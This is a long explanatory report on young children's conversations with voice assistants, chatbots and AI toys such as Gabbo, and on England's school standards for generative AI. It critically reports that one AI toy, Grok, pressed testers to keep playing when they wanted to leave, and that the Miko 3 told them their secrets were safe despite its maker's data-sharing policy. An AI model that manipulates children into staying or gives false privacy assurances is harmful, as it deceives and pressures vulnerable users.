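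Gampe and Zahner-Ritter's (2021) poster, *Differences between human- and robot- directed speech and communication?*, gives early results from half of the 50 children. After misunderstandings, those who thought Sila was a machine tended to say less and to speak more slowly and at a lower pitch. Cohn and colleagues (2024) found instead that school-age children raised their pitch for Alexa. It is therefore doubtful that children have one special voice for machines, as many adults have for babies.

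Repair also offers some evidence about whether children confuse machines with people. Li and colleagues asked the children general questions, such as whether a tree thinks for itself or a robot knows what it is. Children who attributed more of a mind to such things attempted more repairs, whether their partner was human or not. The paper's abstract describes this link as stronger with AI, but the statistical test found no reliable difference. A child who lets a chatbot's mistake pass therefore probably doesn't take it for a person. She may just think correcting it isn't worth the trouble. That is reassuring about her beliefs, but she also gets less practice in making herself understood.

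Children can be persistent with machines when they care about the result. In a two-week school workshop, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, had 76 children aged seven to nine design talking versions of their own toys with a language model. When a toy didn't behave as they expected, the children typically corrected it, kept trying and tested it again, though few went back to change its settings. They were older than most of the children in the other studies and had decided what their toys should be like. Their teachers could also make the toys give wrong facts, so that the class would learn to question what the toys said.

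*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) similarly describes children who repeated themselves, moved closer and raised their voices when an AI toy did not respond. Neither study compared the toys with a human partner, so neither contradicts the finding that children try harder with people.

### Why children ask a machine about itself

Kanda and colleagues saw a decline in personal questions with a school robot, and Oh and colleagues saw one with a chatbot. This suggests that curiosity and play prompt many of these questions.

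The workshop by Xiao and colleagues supports that interpretation. The children most often asked their toys about identity and knowledge, although they had written the toys' identities themselves. When they asked a toy who it was, they were presumably checking whether their instructions had worked.

Oh and colleagues also asked children whether it was all right to leave Alexa in the cold or throw it in a box, and why. The children mostly objected that Alexa would stop being useful or that it had cost a lot, and one compared this treatment to "buying an entire house and smashing it."

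Still, the decline doesn't rule out that children really believe somebody is there. People remember a friend's age, so they don't keep asking for it either. The things children say instead of asking these questions are more informative. In Oh's study they shifted toward requests for help, which fits a tool better than a friend. A child who began telling the chatbot about her day would be more likely to see it as company.

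Preschoolers may be asking for different reasons. In recordings of 43 children aged three to ten talking with Alexa, the younger and less experienced children were more likely to ask about themselves and their surroundings, for example "What is my sister's name?" A child who asks this in earnest is wrong about what Alexa knows, whatever she thinks Alexa is. Play and novelty explain school-age children's personal questions better than a fixed belief does, but we can't tell from either study of the decline whether this is also true of four-year-olds.

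### A made-up word that children took home

Parents also worry that children will talk to people as they talk to machines. In a 2016 blog post, the parent of a four-year-old complained that Alexa responded even when the child was rude, and so encouraged the child to boss others around. Bad manners develop slowly and have many causes, which makes the worry hard to test. Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, instead tested whether children would use a word with people after learning it from a machine, which is quicker to test.

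Researchers brought 22 children aged five to ten into a laboratory to chat with a tablet character that a hidden researcher controlled. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the character slowed down, and the rest did so after one to three reminders. Each child then talked with a second character, with a parent and with a researcher they had not met before. Each of these partners slowed their speech at some point without mentioning the word. Finally, the parents slowed their speech again at home.

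| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent at home, by the parent's report | 11 of 20 (55%) |

(Three parents forgot to slow down in the laboratory or did not do so in time.)

Children learned a new way of speaking from a machine within minutes, and about half of them went on to use it at home. They said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully or affectionately. One girl beamed and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying the word. Several parents described it as an inside joke. When the researcher asked questions very slowly, most children waited politely, and some glanced at their parents and grinned.

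The experiment doesn't establish that giving orders to a machine makes children rude. "Bungo" is an inoffensive nonsense word, and the character openly taught it as a trick that worked. To pick up rudeness from Alexa, a child would have to learn that leaving out "please" has no consequences, then assume the same is true of people. Children might also have brought home a funny word from a cousin or a cartoon. Hiniker and colleagues had no comparison group that learned the word from a person, so they can't show that the machine made any difference.

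The low figure for the researcher is encouraging because it suggests that children adjust to the person in front of them. But it is hard to interpret, because the researcher always came last and some children may have been too shy to say "bungo" to an unfamiliar adult. If children drop their manners with anyone, it will probably be with family, such as a younger brother, because shyness wouldn't hold them back. The children in the study used the word most freely with their parents.

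Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that the children were playing with someone they loved, not starting to treat a parent like a robot, but that talking to machines might still subtly affect children's habits, such as their tone of voice. One lab visit and a follow-up at home within about a day could hardly reveal such a change.

### Evidence on politeness

Direct evidence about manners is scarce, and most of it concerns attempts to improve them. Bonfert and colleagues (2018) had college students use a digital assistant that refused impolite requests. These students became more polite to it than students whose assistant accepted any request, but they may only have learned what it took to get an answer. Mandagere (2020) studied five families whose voice assistant praised polite requests. Parents reported that their children, aged five to thirteen, used more polite language afterwards.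 The study had no comparison group, and parents who know a study is about politeness may notice or encourage it more.

Neither study tested whether children who order a machine about become ruder to people, so this worry has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. The Scottish pupils in Andries and Robertson's study, however, generally thought it wrong to be rude to a voice assistant.

Amazon has given Alexa a feature that praises children for polite language. Adults usually explain "please" and "thank you" by pointing to the other person's feelings, so a young child who has to thank a smart speaker may reasonably conclude that it has feelings too. Parents can avoid this by giving a different reason, for instance that the family speaks politely because people in the room are listening.

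## Gabbo, a talking toy, and the question of a child's sense of self

Unlike smart speakers and reading tutors, which have a job besides conversation, AI toys are often sold as companions, for children as young as three. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports estimated worldwide sales of 22 million in 2025. Gabbo, a soft, screen-free robot made by Curio, uses a large language model to hold open-ended conversations. Researchers in England and the United States have watched children play with it, and their observations bear on whether a machine that praises a child, remembers what she tells it and calls itself her friend could affect her sense of who she is.

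### Fourteen children playing with Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published the first report of their project, AI in the Early Years, in March 2026. They searched for earlier research on toys like Gabbo and found only seven studies, all from 2019 to 2022, before language models became common. Their study involved 14 children aged three to five at children's centres in London and focused on disadvantaged areas, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The researchers filmed the children playing with Gabbo, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation along. They also surveyed early years staff and held focus groups and workshops with staff and 19 leaders of children's charities.

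Goodacre and Gibson kept the study small so that they could observe the play in detail. A study of fourteen children can show that something happens, but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Filming the same children with an ordinary soft toy would also have helped, because children hug and confide in soft toys too.

The children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and one suggested playing hide-and-seek with it. Goodacre said that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations. When a five-year-old told the toy "I love you," it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked how she would like to proceed. The reply reads like a safety message for adults, and a five-year-old could easily think it meant she had done something wrong.

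In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), Gibson said the reply might be overcompensation. She didn't think the toy should say it loved the child. It might instead call the child's remark sweet, explain that it was just a toy and a bot, add "I don't have feelings like you do" and invite a hug. That would be much kinder, but Gibson said families would need to try it first. The words "like you do" don't rule out feelings of another sort, and a child who thinks Alexa sulks may well take them to mean that the toy has some.

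Gabbo also responded poorly when a three-year-old said "I'm sad." It misheard, said it was "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026) describes what may be the same moment, but in its version a parent told the child "You're sad," and the toy responded as if the remark were meant for it. In both accounts the toy's hearing was at fault, but a three-year-old wouldn't know that. Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get comfort from neither.

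Gabbo was also poor at pretending. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It told other children it couldn't hold a cushion and that it didn't sleep. The one long stretch of pretend play was a rocket countdown, in which the child and the toy took turns. Goodacre suspects this worked because the toy had started the game. Two children playing together have to negotiate the game, but she wonders whether pretending with Gabbo succeeds only when the toy chooses it.

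These refusals were at least truthful. Goodacre uses the term "relational integrity" for a toy's responsibility to convey that it is a computer, is not alive and has no feelings, and "I don't sleep" conveys that. But a father who shuts his eyes and snores isn't deceiving his daughter either, because they both know it's a game. To play along and still be honest, a toy would have to distinguish an invitation to pretend from a sincere question.

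Other problems were more mechanical. The microphone did not pick up speech while Gabbo was talking, which disrupted a counting game, and the toy mistook parents' voices for the child's. Children of this age like to bring their parents into a game, but Goodacre found that this was virtually impossible with Gabbo. Some children carried on regardless, while others became visibly frustrated.

The claim that AI toys help children's language rests on opinion, because the study's play sessions did not test whether the children's language improved. Most parents and educators in the study thought the toys could help children learn to communicate. In the preprint *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, early years staff thought the toys might help with language but should not act as friends. The storybook trials are better evidence that a talking machine can help, but those machines asked planned questions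 about a book. A toy that can't hear a child while it talks may help much less.

Goodacre and Gibson recommend limits on how far toys may encourage children to befriend or confide in them, along with clearer privacy policies and labels. According to The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, they also want language model companies to give access only to toy makers who can show that they design ethically. They advise families to keep AI toys in shared rooms and to join in the play. Such advice seems needed, since nearly half of the staff in their survey did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for young children. Some American lawmakers would go further and ban the toys, at least temporarily.

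### Eight children who lost patience

Eight children aged six to eleven took part in the University of Washington study, *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, and five of them were eight or younger. In two sessions in October 2025, they played in small groups with Gabbo or one of two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok. The toys have different characters but the same underlying AI. The children belonged to a group that helps adults design technology, so they had practice in criticizing gadgets. Three of them used AI daily.

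The children began with questions people ask a new acquaintance, such as the toy's name and birthday. When one toy said its favorite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them, Ivy, hugged it. She was disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, which she thought it needed "so it can talk to us whenever they want." Another child, Elias, tickled a toy's toes and wished it would laugh.

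The toys also failed to follow some requests. They were supposed to stop at the words "go to sleep," but when Elias said "go to bed," the toy kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." The toys answered some requests for music by saying to use Curio's app, which two children described as advertising. A girl who asked for a story got either silence or a question about what she would like to do today, and concluded that "this thing does not work."

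The children's curiosity gave way to testing and teasing. One boy set the toy harder and harder sums and cheered when it couldn't follow. Another child found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12." The children called the toys ugly, dumb and evil and joked about throwing one in the ocean. One boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, which the toy misheard as something about rocks. The toys stayed friendly throughout and often apologized.

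The researchers think that this friendliness encouraged worse behavior, because nothing the children said had any consequences. They fear that young children may conclude that any way of treating a partner is acceptable. They may be right, but the children may also have felt free to be rude because they had decided that nobody was there to mind. Children in groups also encourage one another to misbehave. The sessions provided no evidence that any of the children were ruder to people afterwards.

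As a remedy, the researchers ask how toys might set boundaries, resist or "signal discomfort." This is hard to reconcile with Goodacre's relational integrity, because signalling discomfort implies that the toy can feel it. A toy could avoid the conflict by ending the game when a child is abusive and explaining that people don't like insults, without claiming to be hurt.

The two studies differed in more than the children's ages, so they don't show that children love such toys at four and despise them at eight. The Cambridge children had a parent with them, while the Washington children had their peers watching. The Washington children's impatience is also weak evidence of how a child would treat a toy that worked.

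### Seeing oneself through others

Neither team measured how the children thought about themselves, so the link between talking toys and a sense of self depends on theories about people. Whether these theories apply to machines is an open question.

In *Human Nature and the Social Order* (1902), the American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley described the looking-glass self. A person imagines how she appears to someone else, then how that person judges her, and feels something like pride or shame as a result. A girl who shows her drawing to her grandmother learns about both the drawing and herself as a girl who draws.

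A toy that praises nearly everything could become another, very flattering onlooker in this process. The kind of praise would probably matter more than the amount. Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck (1999) had five- and six-year-olds act out scenes in which a teacher praised their work. The teacher told some children that they were good or clever, and praised others for their effort or method. When the scenes turned to mistakes, the children who had been called good or clever judged themselves more harshly and were less willing to keep trying. When Elias told his Curio toy that he was smarter than it was, it replied that he was really smart, which is the kind of praise those children had received.

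But Cooley's second step requires someone who judges. If a child thinks the toy has no opinions, she shouldn't learn anything about herself from its praise. Elias responded to the compliment by calling the toy "fake." However, B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass (1997) found that flattery from a computer pleased adults even when they knew it had nothing to do with their performance. Praise from a machine might therefore affect a child's mood without changing her opinion of herself.

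An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would send some children home for several weeks with a toy that calls them clever, and others with the same toy programmed to comment on what they did. Before and after, two puppets would make opposite claims, such as being good or bad at puzzles, and the child would say which puppet was more like her. The researchers would also watch how she coped with a puzzle she couldn't solve. The results would support Cooley's account if the flattered children changed more, and especially if the change was largest in those who believed the toy had opinions of them.

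The philosopher George Herbert Mead gave other people a more active part. According to *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), a posthumous book based on his lectures, a child at play takes one role at a time, such as a mother or a police officer. In an organized game like baseball, she has to keep in mind everybody's role and what the others expect of her, all at once. By taking their point of view, she comes to see herself as one member of a group.

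This requires partners who hold a position of their own. Elias told his toy that he was in college and it was in pre-K, and it cheerfully accepted whatever role he gave it, though it mixed the roles up. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, points out that an AI may disagree with a child but has no needs to negotiate and no feelings to hurt. It cites the pediatric surgeon Dana Suskind's argument that friction with other people is useful because children learn to repair relationships. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (Çeri and Yılmaz, 2026) similarly argues that emotional reciprocity requires both sides' feelings to change. It acknowledges that some of the studies behind its argument involved older children.

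Such arguments show that the two kinds of conversation differ, but not that the difference is harmful. A child who argues with her brother all morning may lose nothing by spending half an hour with an agreeable robot. To confirm the worry, researchers would have to find that children with such a toy became worse at settling disputes with other children. They would also need to record how much time each child spent with playmates. If the toy group fell behind only because they had seen less of their friends, a tablet or a television could have done the same damage. Falling behind despite equal time with friends would suggest that the children had learned from the toy to expect everyone to give way.

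### Whom a child goes to for comfort

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory from the 1950s onward. Young children stay close to particular carers, protest when separated from them, run to them when frightened and explore more confidently when they are near. Bowlby argued in *Attachment and Loss* that these experiences leave a child with a working model of relationships, which includes expectations about whether other people will help and whether she is the kind of person others help.

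A five-year-old has normally formed her main attachments long before she meets a talking toy, so the toy is unlikely to supply her first model of love. But she could start going to the toy at times when she would otherwise have gone to a parent. If she told Gabbo whenever she was sad and it changed the subject each time, she might come to expect that nobody is interested in her sadness. A more capable toy might console her quite well, but then her mother would never find out that she had been sad.

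Although such a toy has no feelings to hurt, it can still give a child the sense that it depends on her. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two children, aged five and six, who named an AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow around its ear and put it to bed among their stuffed animals. When its battery ran low, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he searched the house without being prompted to ask an adult. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a theoretical paper that isn't specifically about children, argues that AI companions make people want to give care as well as receive comfort.

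Common Sense Media (2026) advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, partly on the ground that the toys create attachment by design. Whether children actually become attached to them is a separate question. *DinoCompanion* (2025) presents a robot based on attachment theory and a test of ten skills that a sensitive carer would have. A high score on the test would show that a robot behaves somewhat like a good parent, but not that any child is attached to it.

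To show attachment, researchers would have to watch the child. They could put her in a mildly stressful situation with her mother and her toy both in the room, and see which she went to. They could also take the toy away "for repair" and compare her distress with that of a child who had to give up an ordinary teddy bear. To show harm, they would have to follow families for months and see whether children who confided in a toy began telling their parents less.

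Another test would be whether she accepted a replacement. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) told children aged three to six that a machine could make perfect copies of things. Those with a beloved toy or blanket mostly wanted the original back. But an AI toy's character is in its software as well as its plush body. The Washington researchers gave the children unfinished comics, one of which showed a broken toy whose voice came back from a different toy. A child who accepted the new body would presumably be attached to the voice, which a company can change or withdraw.

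### Talking about yesterday

The psychologists Katherine Nelson and Robyn Fivush explained in *The Emergence of Autobiographical Memory* (2004) how children come to have a life story. Small children remember events, but they learn to turn them into an account of their own past largely by talking with adults. For example, a father might ask his daughter what she did when the dog barked, add what she leaves out, and say that she was brave. Over many such conversations, she comes to sense that she is the same person she was last summer and gets some idea of what that person is like.

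Some experimental evidence supports the claim about adults. Carole Peterson, Beulah Jesso and Allyssa McCabe (1999) encouraged mothers of three- and four-year-olds to talk more about past events and ask more open questions. A year after the program ended, these mothers' children told better stories about their experiences than children in a comparison group.

Curio's toys can remember earlier conversations, according to UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), so a toy could take part in this kind of talk. Under the theory, a toy that asked open questions about the day might help a child whose parents rarely do. But the toy wasn't at the beach and has only what its microphone picked up, so it can't correct the child's account or tell her that she was frightened at first but not later. Gabbo also confused parents' voices with children's. A toy that made this mistake while storing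 memories might later tell a girl that she hates swimming because her mother once said "I hate swimming."

A company could also charge for memory. In another of the Washington comics, a toy had forgotten a child's school friends and offered to improve its memory for $4.99 a month. The girl who completed the comic questioned the price, as though the toy could lower it.

To test this, researchers could stage an event, such as a visit from a clown, and have children talk about it afterwards with a parent, with a toy or with nobody. The toy would include a harmless error in its version. Adults can also plant false details in young children's memories, so the parents would need to make a similar error for a fair comparison. Months later, a different adult would ask the children what had happened and how they had behaved. If the toy's phrases and its error turned up in their accounts, the toy would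 have contributed to what those children believed about their own past.

### What researchers have found so far

Direct evidence on this is sparse. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. Only 5.26 percent, which would be two out of 38, covered how AI affects the formation of relationships and attachments. They call this a share of published research, but it measures what organizations write about and is little guide to how many experiments exist.

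Besides measuring trust, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi asked six- to nine-year-olds how much they would like to be friends with each robot. On a scale from 0 to 3, the children gave 2.03 to a robot that could think, 1.98 to one that could feel happy or sad, and 1.27 to one with no such description. Younger children were keener than older ones. So a company that describes its toy as having thoughts and feelings can expect more children to want it as a friend. It is less clear whether they would treat it as one, since the children in the study saw only pictures. When Xiao and colleagues had pupils design their own AI toys, only 16 of the 71 toys were for companionship or emotional support.

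In the longest follow-up, *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) returned to families who had hosted a reading robot for several months in 2021, when their children were three to six. Four years later, 18 of the 19 families they reached still had it, although the children had outgrown its lessons. Some families kept it charged or played music on it, and some passed it on with a kind of retirement ceremony. Zhao and McEwen interpret this partly as emotional attachment. They may be right, but families also keep mementos such as a child's first shoes, and many people hesitate to throw away an expensive device that still works. The study can't show whether the children ever went to the robot for comfort, or whether it changed how they related to other people.

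The nearest research on self-concept concerns users of companion apps in China, not young children. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* proposes that attachment to an AI companion makes people's ideas of themselves clearer, because they can try out different ways of describing themselves without fear of judgment. People worry that toys will have the opposite effect, and this hypothesis concerns users who already have a formed sense of self. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of a companion chatbot service over time, found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This gives some support to the fear that AI replaces people. But people who withdraw from others may also turn to chatbots, and preschoolers, unlike app users, don't arrange their own social lives.

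### Dolls and invented friends

Children have long loved things that cannot love them back, and this does not seem to harm them. A bear or a blanket can comfort a child while she learns to be apart from her parents. Marjorie Taylor and colleagues (2004) found that about two-thirds of children had had an imaginary companion by the age of seven, counting toys that they treated as living characters. Taylor and Stephanie Carlson (1997) had earlier found that four-year-olds with rich fantasy lives were better than others at understanding false beliefs. Children with invented friends generally know that they made them up, and some tell researchers so. A girl who kisses Gabbo may be treating it as other children treat a bear or an invented friend.

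With a responsive toy, the child no longer invents the other half of the conversation. When a girl pretends that her doll admires her drawing, she supplies the admiration herself, so she learns nothing from it about how others see her. Gabbo's praise comes from outside her, as her grandmother's does, but not from someone who knows her and has looked at the drawing. Jason Yip, one of the Washington researchers, told UW News that children used to give a toy their own imagination, whereas now the toy has an "imitation of imagination." This change is relevant to all four theories because each depends on responses that the child did not invent.

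Dolls and imaginary friends do not always do as they are told, though. In Taylor's interviews, many children complained that their imaginary friends were bossy, turned up at the wrong time or refused to share. These children were inventing the friction that Suskind finds valuable. The Curio toys often failed to do as they were told too, but only because they misunderstood, and they never acted cross.

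Unlike a doll, a talking toy can also press a child to keep playing. WIRED reports that when testers from the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organization, told Curio's Grok that they wanted to leave, it tried to keep them playing. A rival robot, the Miko 3, told the testers that their secrets were safe with it, although its maker's privacy policies allow the company to share data with third parties. Goodacre did not see Gabbo press children to stay, so this behavior evidently isn't universal, and manufacturers could remove it without making their toys less fun.

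Perhaps a clumsy toy teaches children the difference between machines and people better than a lesson would. The Washington children needed only two sessions to find their toys' limits. But younger children may interpret a toy's failures differently. If some children think a silent chatbot is tired or hungry, a three-year-old who tells a toy she is sad and gets no answer could decide that it doesn't care about her. Researchers could find out by asking children, right after such a failure, why the toy didn't answer.

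Even if the toy's clumsiness protects children, it may not last. Curio told WIRED that the technology continues to improve on misunderstandings and weak pretend play. An opinion article on the news site Common Dreams argues that more empathic toys would be worse, because they could displace more of a child's time with people. But not every improvement would have that effect. A toy that let a father join the rocket countdown would be better company for both of them, while Goodacre has reason to worry about one that was better at consoling a child alone in her room.

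## England's school standards: AI products that do not say "I" or pose as a person

Parents decide whether to buy a toy like Gabbo, but schools choose the AI products that young children use in class. England's Department for Education has asked the makers of those products not to let them pose as people. This is part of its product safety standards for schools and colleges, *Generative AI* (2026). The department first published the standards in January 2025, and on 19 January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

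Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, announced the additions in London. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, she called AI that mimics people's social cues "a machine in human's clothing." She argued that such AI can lead children to trust it too much and overshare.

### What the standards ask for

The section on emotional and social development says developers should not make products that imply they have emotions, consciousness, personhood, agency or identity. A product should describe its function instead of speaking as if it were a person. The standards give "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" as a good example and "I think" as a bad one. Products should also avoid names, avatars and characters that could suggest a person.

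The standards make an exception for role-play that has a teaching purpose, a time limit and a clear visual boundary. For example, a program could play a French shopkeeper for ten minutes of language practice, but it couldn't keep that persona for the rest of the year.

Under the standards, the product should also keep its prompts to the learning task and not invite pupils to talk about personal or emotional matters. It should avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" and remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships, perhaps by suggesting that they ask a classmate or teacher. It also needs default time limits, though the standards don't specify how long. The product first suggests a break. At the hard limit, it ends the session and stays locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason.

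The product also has to monitor for signs of attachment, such as repeated greetings, reluctance to stop, or talk about feelings and family. Teachers receive reports on every pupil's use. If a pattern looks worrying or a pupil keeps sharing personal information, the product should notify the designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

Fluffo, the storytelling panda with a home in the mountains, would break several of these rules unless a school could justify it as role-play. Telling a story together arguably is role-play, but it isn't obvious what boundary would show a six-year-old that the panda is only a character the program is playing. The department seems to expect hard cases. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the department and the university are collecting imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or fall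 somewhere in between.

The standards apply only to generative AI, so a school reading tutor that plays only recorded lines, as the Google Home speaker did in Xu's experiment, could still call itself Pip and say it loves books. They also don't cover toys sold only for home use.

### Legal force and who checks

The standards are guidance, and most of their rules begin with "we expect" or "should." A company does not break the law by ignoring the rule about "I." The document also summarizes binding laws on matters such as data protection and online safety.

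The standards make suppliers responsible for assuring that their products comply, and name no outside inspector. They suggest that schools use the same text when choosing products. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the EDDS Institute argued that existing checks on educational technology rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent verification of how systems behave. A teacher can see within a minute that a tutor has a name and a face, but needs much longer to find out whether it starts asking about a child's family after three weeks. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the January additions but suspected that many tools then in schools were not ready for them.

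The department has since proposed checking products through a certification scheme, which *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) describes for schools. The consultation opened on 10 November 2026. The department would run the scheme itself, and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The scheme would cover more than generative AI, including filtering tools and pupil record systems. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children." If the scheme goes ahead, the rules on wording may get more attention than they deserve, because a certifier can search a transcript for "I" far more easily than it can judge whether a product cultivates a friendship.

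A week later the government seemed to go further. The minister Paul Waugh, responding to a Conservative question about a "Wild West of AI chatbots," said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). However, the standards list chatbots and personal tutors among the educational uses of AI, and the consultation covers AI tutoring tools. The two positions are compatible only if Waugh meant general-purpose chatbots and not products designed for schools.

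### A tutor's reply, before and after

Suppose a six-year-old is reading aloud to a tutor called Pip the Panda. She reads "house" where the book has "horse," and adds that she is sad because Ella wouldn't play with her. A friendly tutor might reply:

> You're so clever! I think that word is "horse." I love horses! Oh, I get sad too. What happened with Ella? You can tell me anything.

| Part of the reply | Conflict with the standards |
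|---|---|
| Pip the Panda | A name and character that suggest someone |
| "You're so clever!" | Flattery |
| "I think that word is 'horse.'" | An I-statement, and an answer where the standards ask for a hint first |
| "I love horses!" and "I get sad too." | Claims to have emotions |
| "What happened with Ella?" | An invitation to personal disclosure |
| "You can tell me anything." | Nearly the same as "You can trust me" |

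A version that meets the standards might be:

> The first two letters are right. Look at the third letter and read the word again. Please tell your teacher about Ella. Your teacher can help.

The second reply is better teaching because it identifies what the child got right and leaves her to work out the rest, whereas the first praises her for being clever just after she has made a mistake. The second reply also sends her to someone who knows Ella and can do something about the quarrel, and it makes no false claims about the AI's feelings.

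But the reply is colder. The child has said that she is sad, and it moves her along almost as briskly as Gabbo did when it changed the subject. Adding "It's sad when a friend won't play" would help, and that sentence is true even if the machine feels nothing. Yet under the standards, responses to distress should be "non-validating" as well as supportive. The department presumably wants to stop a chatbot from agreeing with a teenager that life is hopeless. Taken literally, though, "non-validating" might also stop a reading tutor from agreeing that it is sad to be left out. This would be a good case for the Oxford collection.

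The child also loses a reason to keep talking. She would have answered "What happened with Ella?" with several sentences, and telling a story about her day is good language practice. Under the standards, she would get that practice with her teacher instead. This works if the teacher has time to listen, which is not certain in a class of thirty.

### Relational and transparent replies

The rules are based on the premise that a child will become less attached to a machine, or trust it more sensibly, if it stops sounding like a person. The experiment that Pilyoung Kim described in her podcast interview tests part of this, but only with adolescents. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Participants read two conversations of about 175 words each between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a project.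 The researchers had generated both conversations with GPT-4.5, and participants did not chat with a chatbot themselves.

In the relational version, the chatbot said it cared about the student and was proud of them, and told them, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and gave similar advice in a more informational tone. The two conversations came in random order, and the adolescents rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

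| Average rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The chatbot's style made the most difference to closeness and human-likeness, which supports the department's standards, and the least difference to trust. Even the transparent chatbot scored above the midpoint of the scale for human-likeness, so a plain style reduced the impression of a person but did not remove it.

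Making a chatbot less warm may make it less helpful. Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful, but their averages differ more for helpfulness than for trust, and they count the difference in trust as an effect. Parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent style, so a school that follows the standards may please parents with a tutor that pupils like less.

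The experiment can't show which features of the chatbot's style affected the adolescents' responses. The relational version combined first-person speech, praise, sympathy and promises, and the student in it also spoke differently, calling the day "awful" and thanking the chatbot. The transparent chatbot never said "I," but it did say that AI "knows" being ignored can be upsetting, which attributes a mind to it in the third person. It also isn't a good example of what the English standards call for, because neither chatbot suggested telling a teacher or parent. The adolescents only read a short conversation, so the experiment shows which style appealed to them but not whether they would become attached to a chatbot over a school year.

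### Whether the word "I" matters

In *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?*, an education podcast from November 2026, Hills and Henkel (2026) asked whether "I" makes a chatbot seem more human, and whether seeming human is what leads children into unhealthy relationships with it. Owen Henkel helped build Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp. His team concentrated on keeping conversations on the subject of math and passing worrying messages to an adult.

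The podcast drew on two studies of adults. In one, a chatbot that called itself "I" seemed no more human or trustworthy than one that called itself "The system," but adding a voice made it seem more human. In the other, a four-week trial with 981 participants (Fang et al., 2025), a more expressive voice did not lead to worse wellbeing than text. How much people used the chatbot and how they perceived it mattered more. Hills and Henkel conclude that rules about wording may not address the underlying safety concerns.

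This is a fair criticism of one rule, but a weaker criticism of the standards as a whole. The standards also call for products to keep prompts to the learning task and send alerts to an adult, as Henkel's team did. Their time limits address heavy use, although heavy use may be a result of poor wellbeing rather than its cause. The studies of adults also can't establish how a six-year-old understands "I", because adults have seen it in thousands of automated messages and may no longer notice it.

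There is some reason to think wording has more influence on young children. In *Do Cavies Talk?*, Patricia Ganea and colleagues (2014) read picture books about unfamiliar animals to children aged three to five. Some children heard factual descriptions, while others heard about animals that talked and had human intentions. The second group attributed more human qualities to the animals afterwards. An AI tutor that talks about its feelings every morning could plausibly have a similar effect on how children see it. However, the books changed what the animals did and wanted, which is a larger change than replacing a pronoun.

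The word "I" alone is probably a weak cue that a speaker is a person, even for a child. Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet, usually calls himself "Elmo" instead of "I," and children still think of him as someone. Parents of toddlers also avoid "I" when they say "Mommy's tired." A tutor named Pip that said "Pip loves horses" would avoid "I" but still imply an emotion, which the standards also forbid. The rules against claimed feelings and personal relationships are therefore likely to do more good than the rule about "I," though that rule makes such claims harder to write.

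Removing the first person from an AI product might even lead children to trust its factual claims too much. Many of the children in Haber's and Astor's studies preferred to ask a machine, probably because they thought it knew more than a person. To such a child, "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" may sound more authoritative than "I think," which people ordinarily use to admit they could be wrong.

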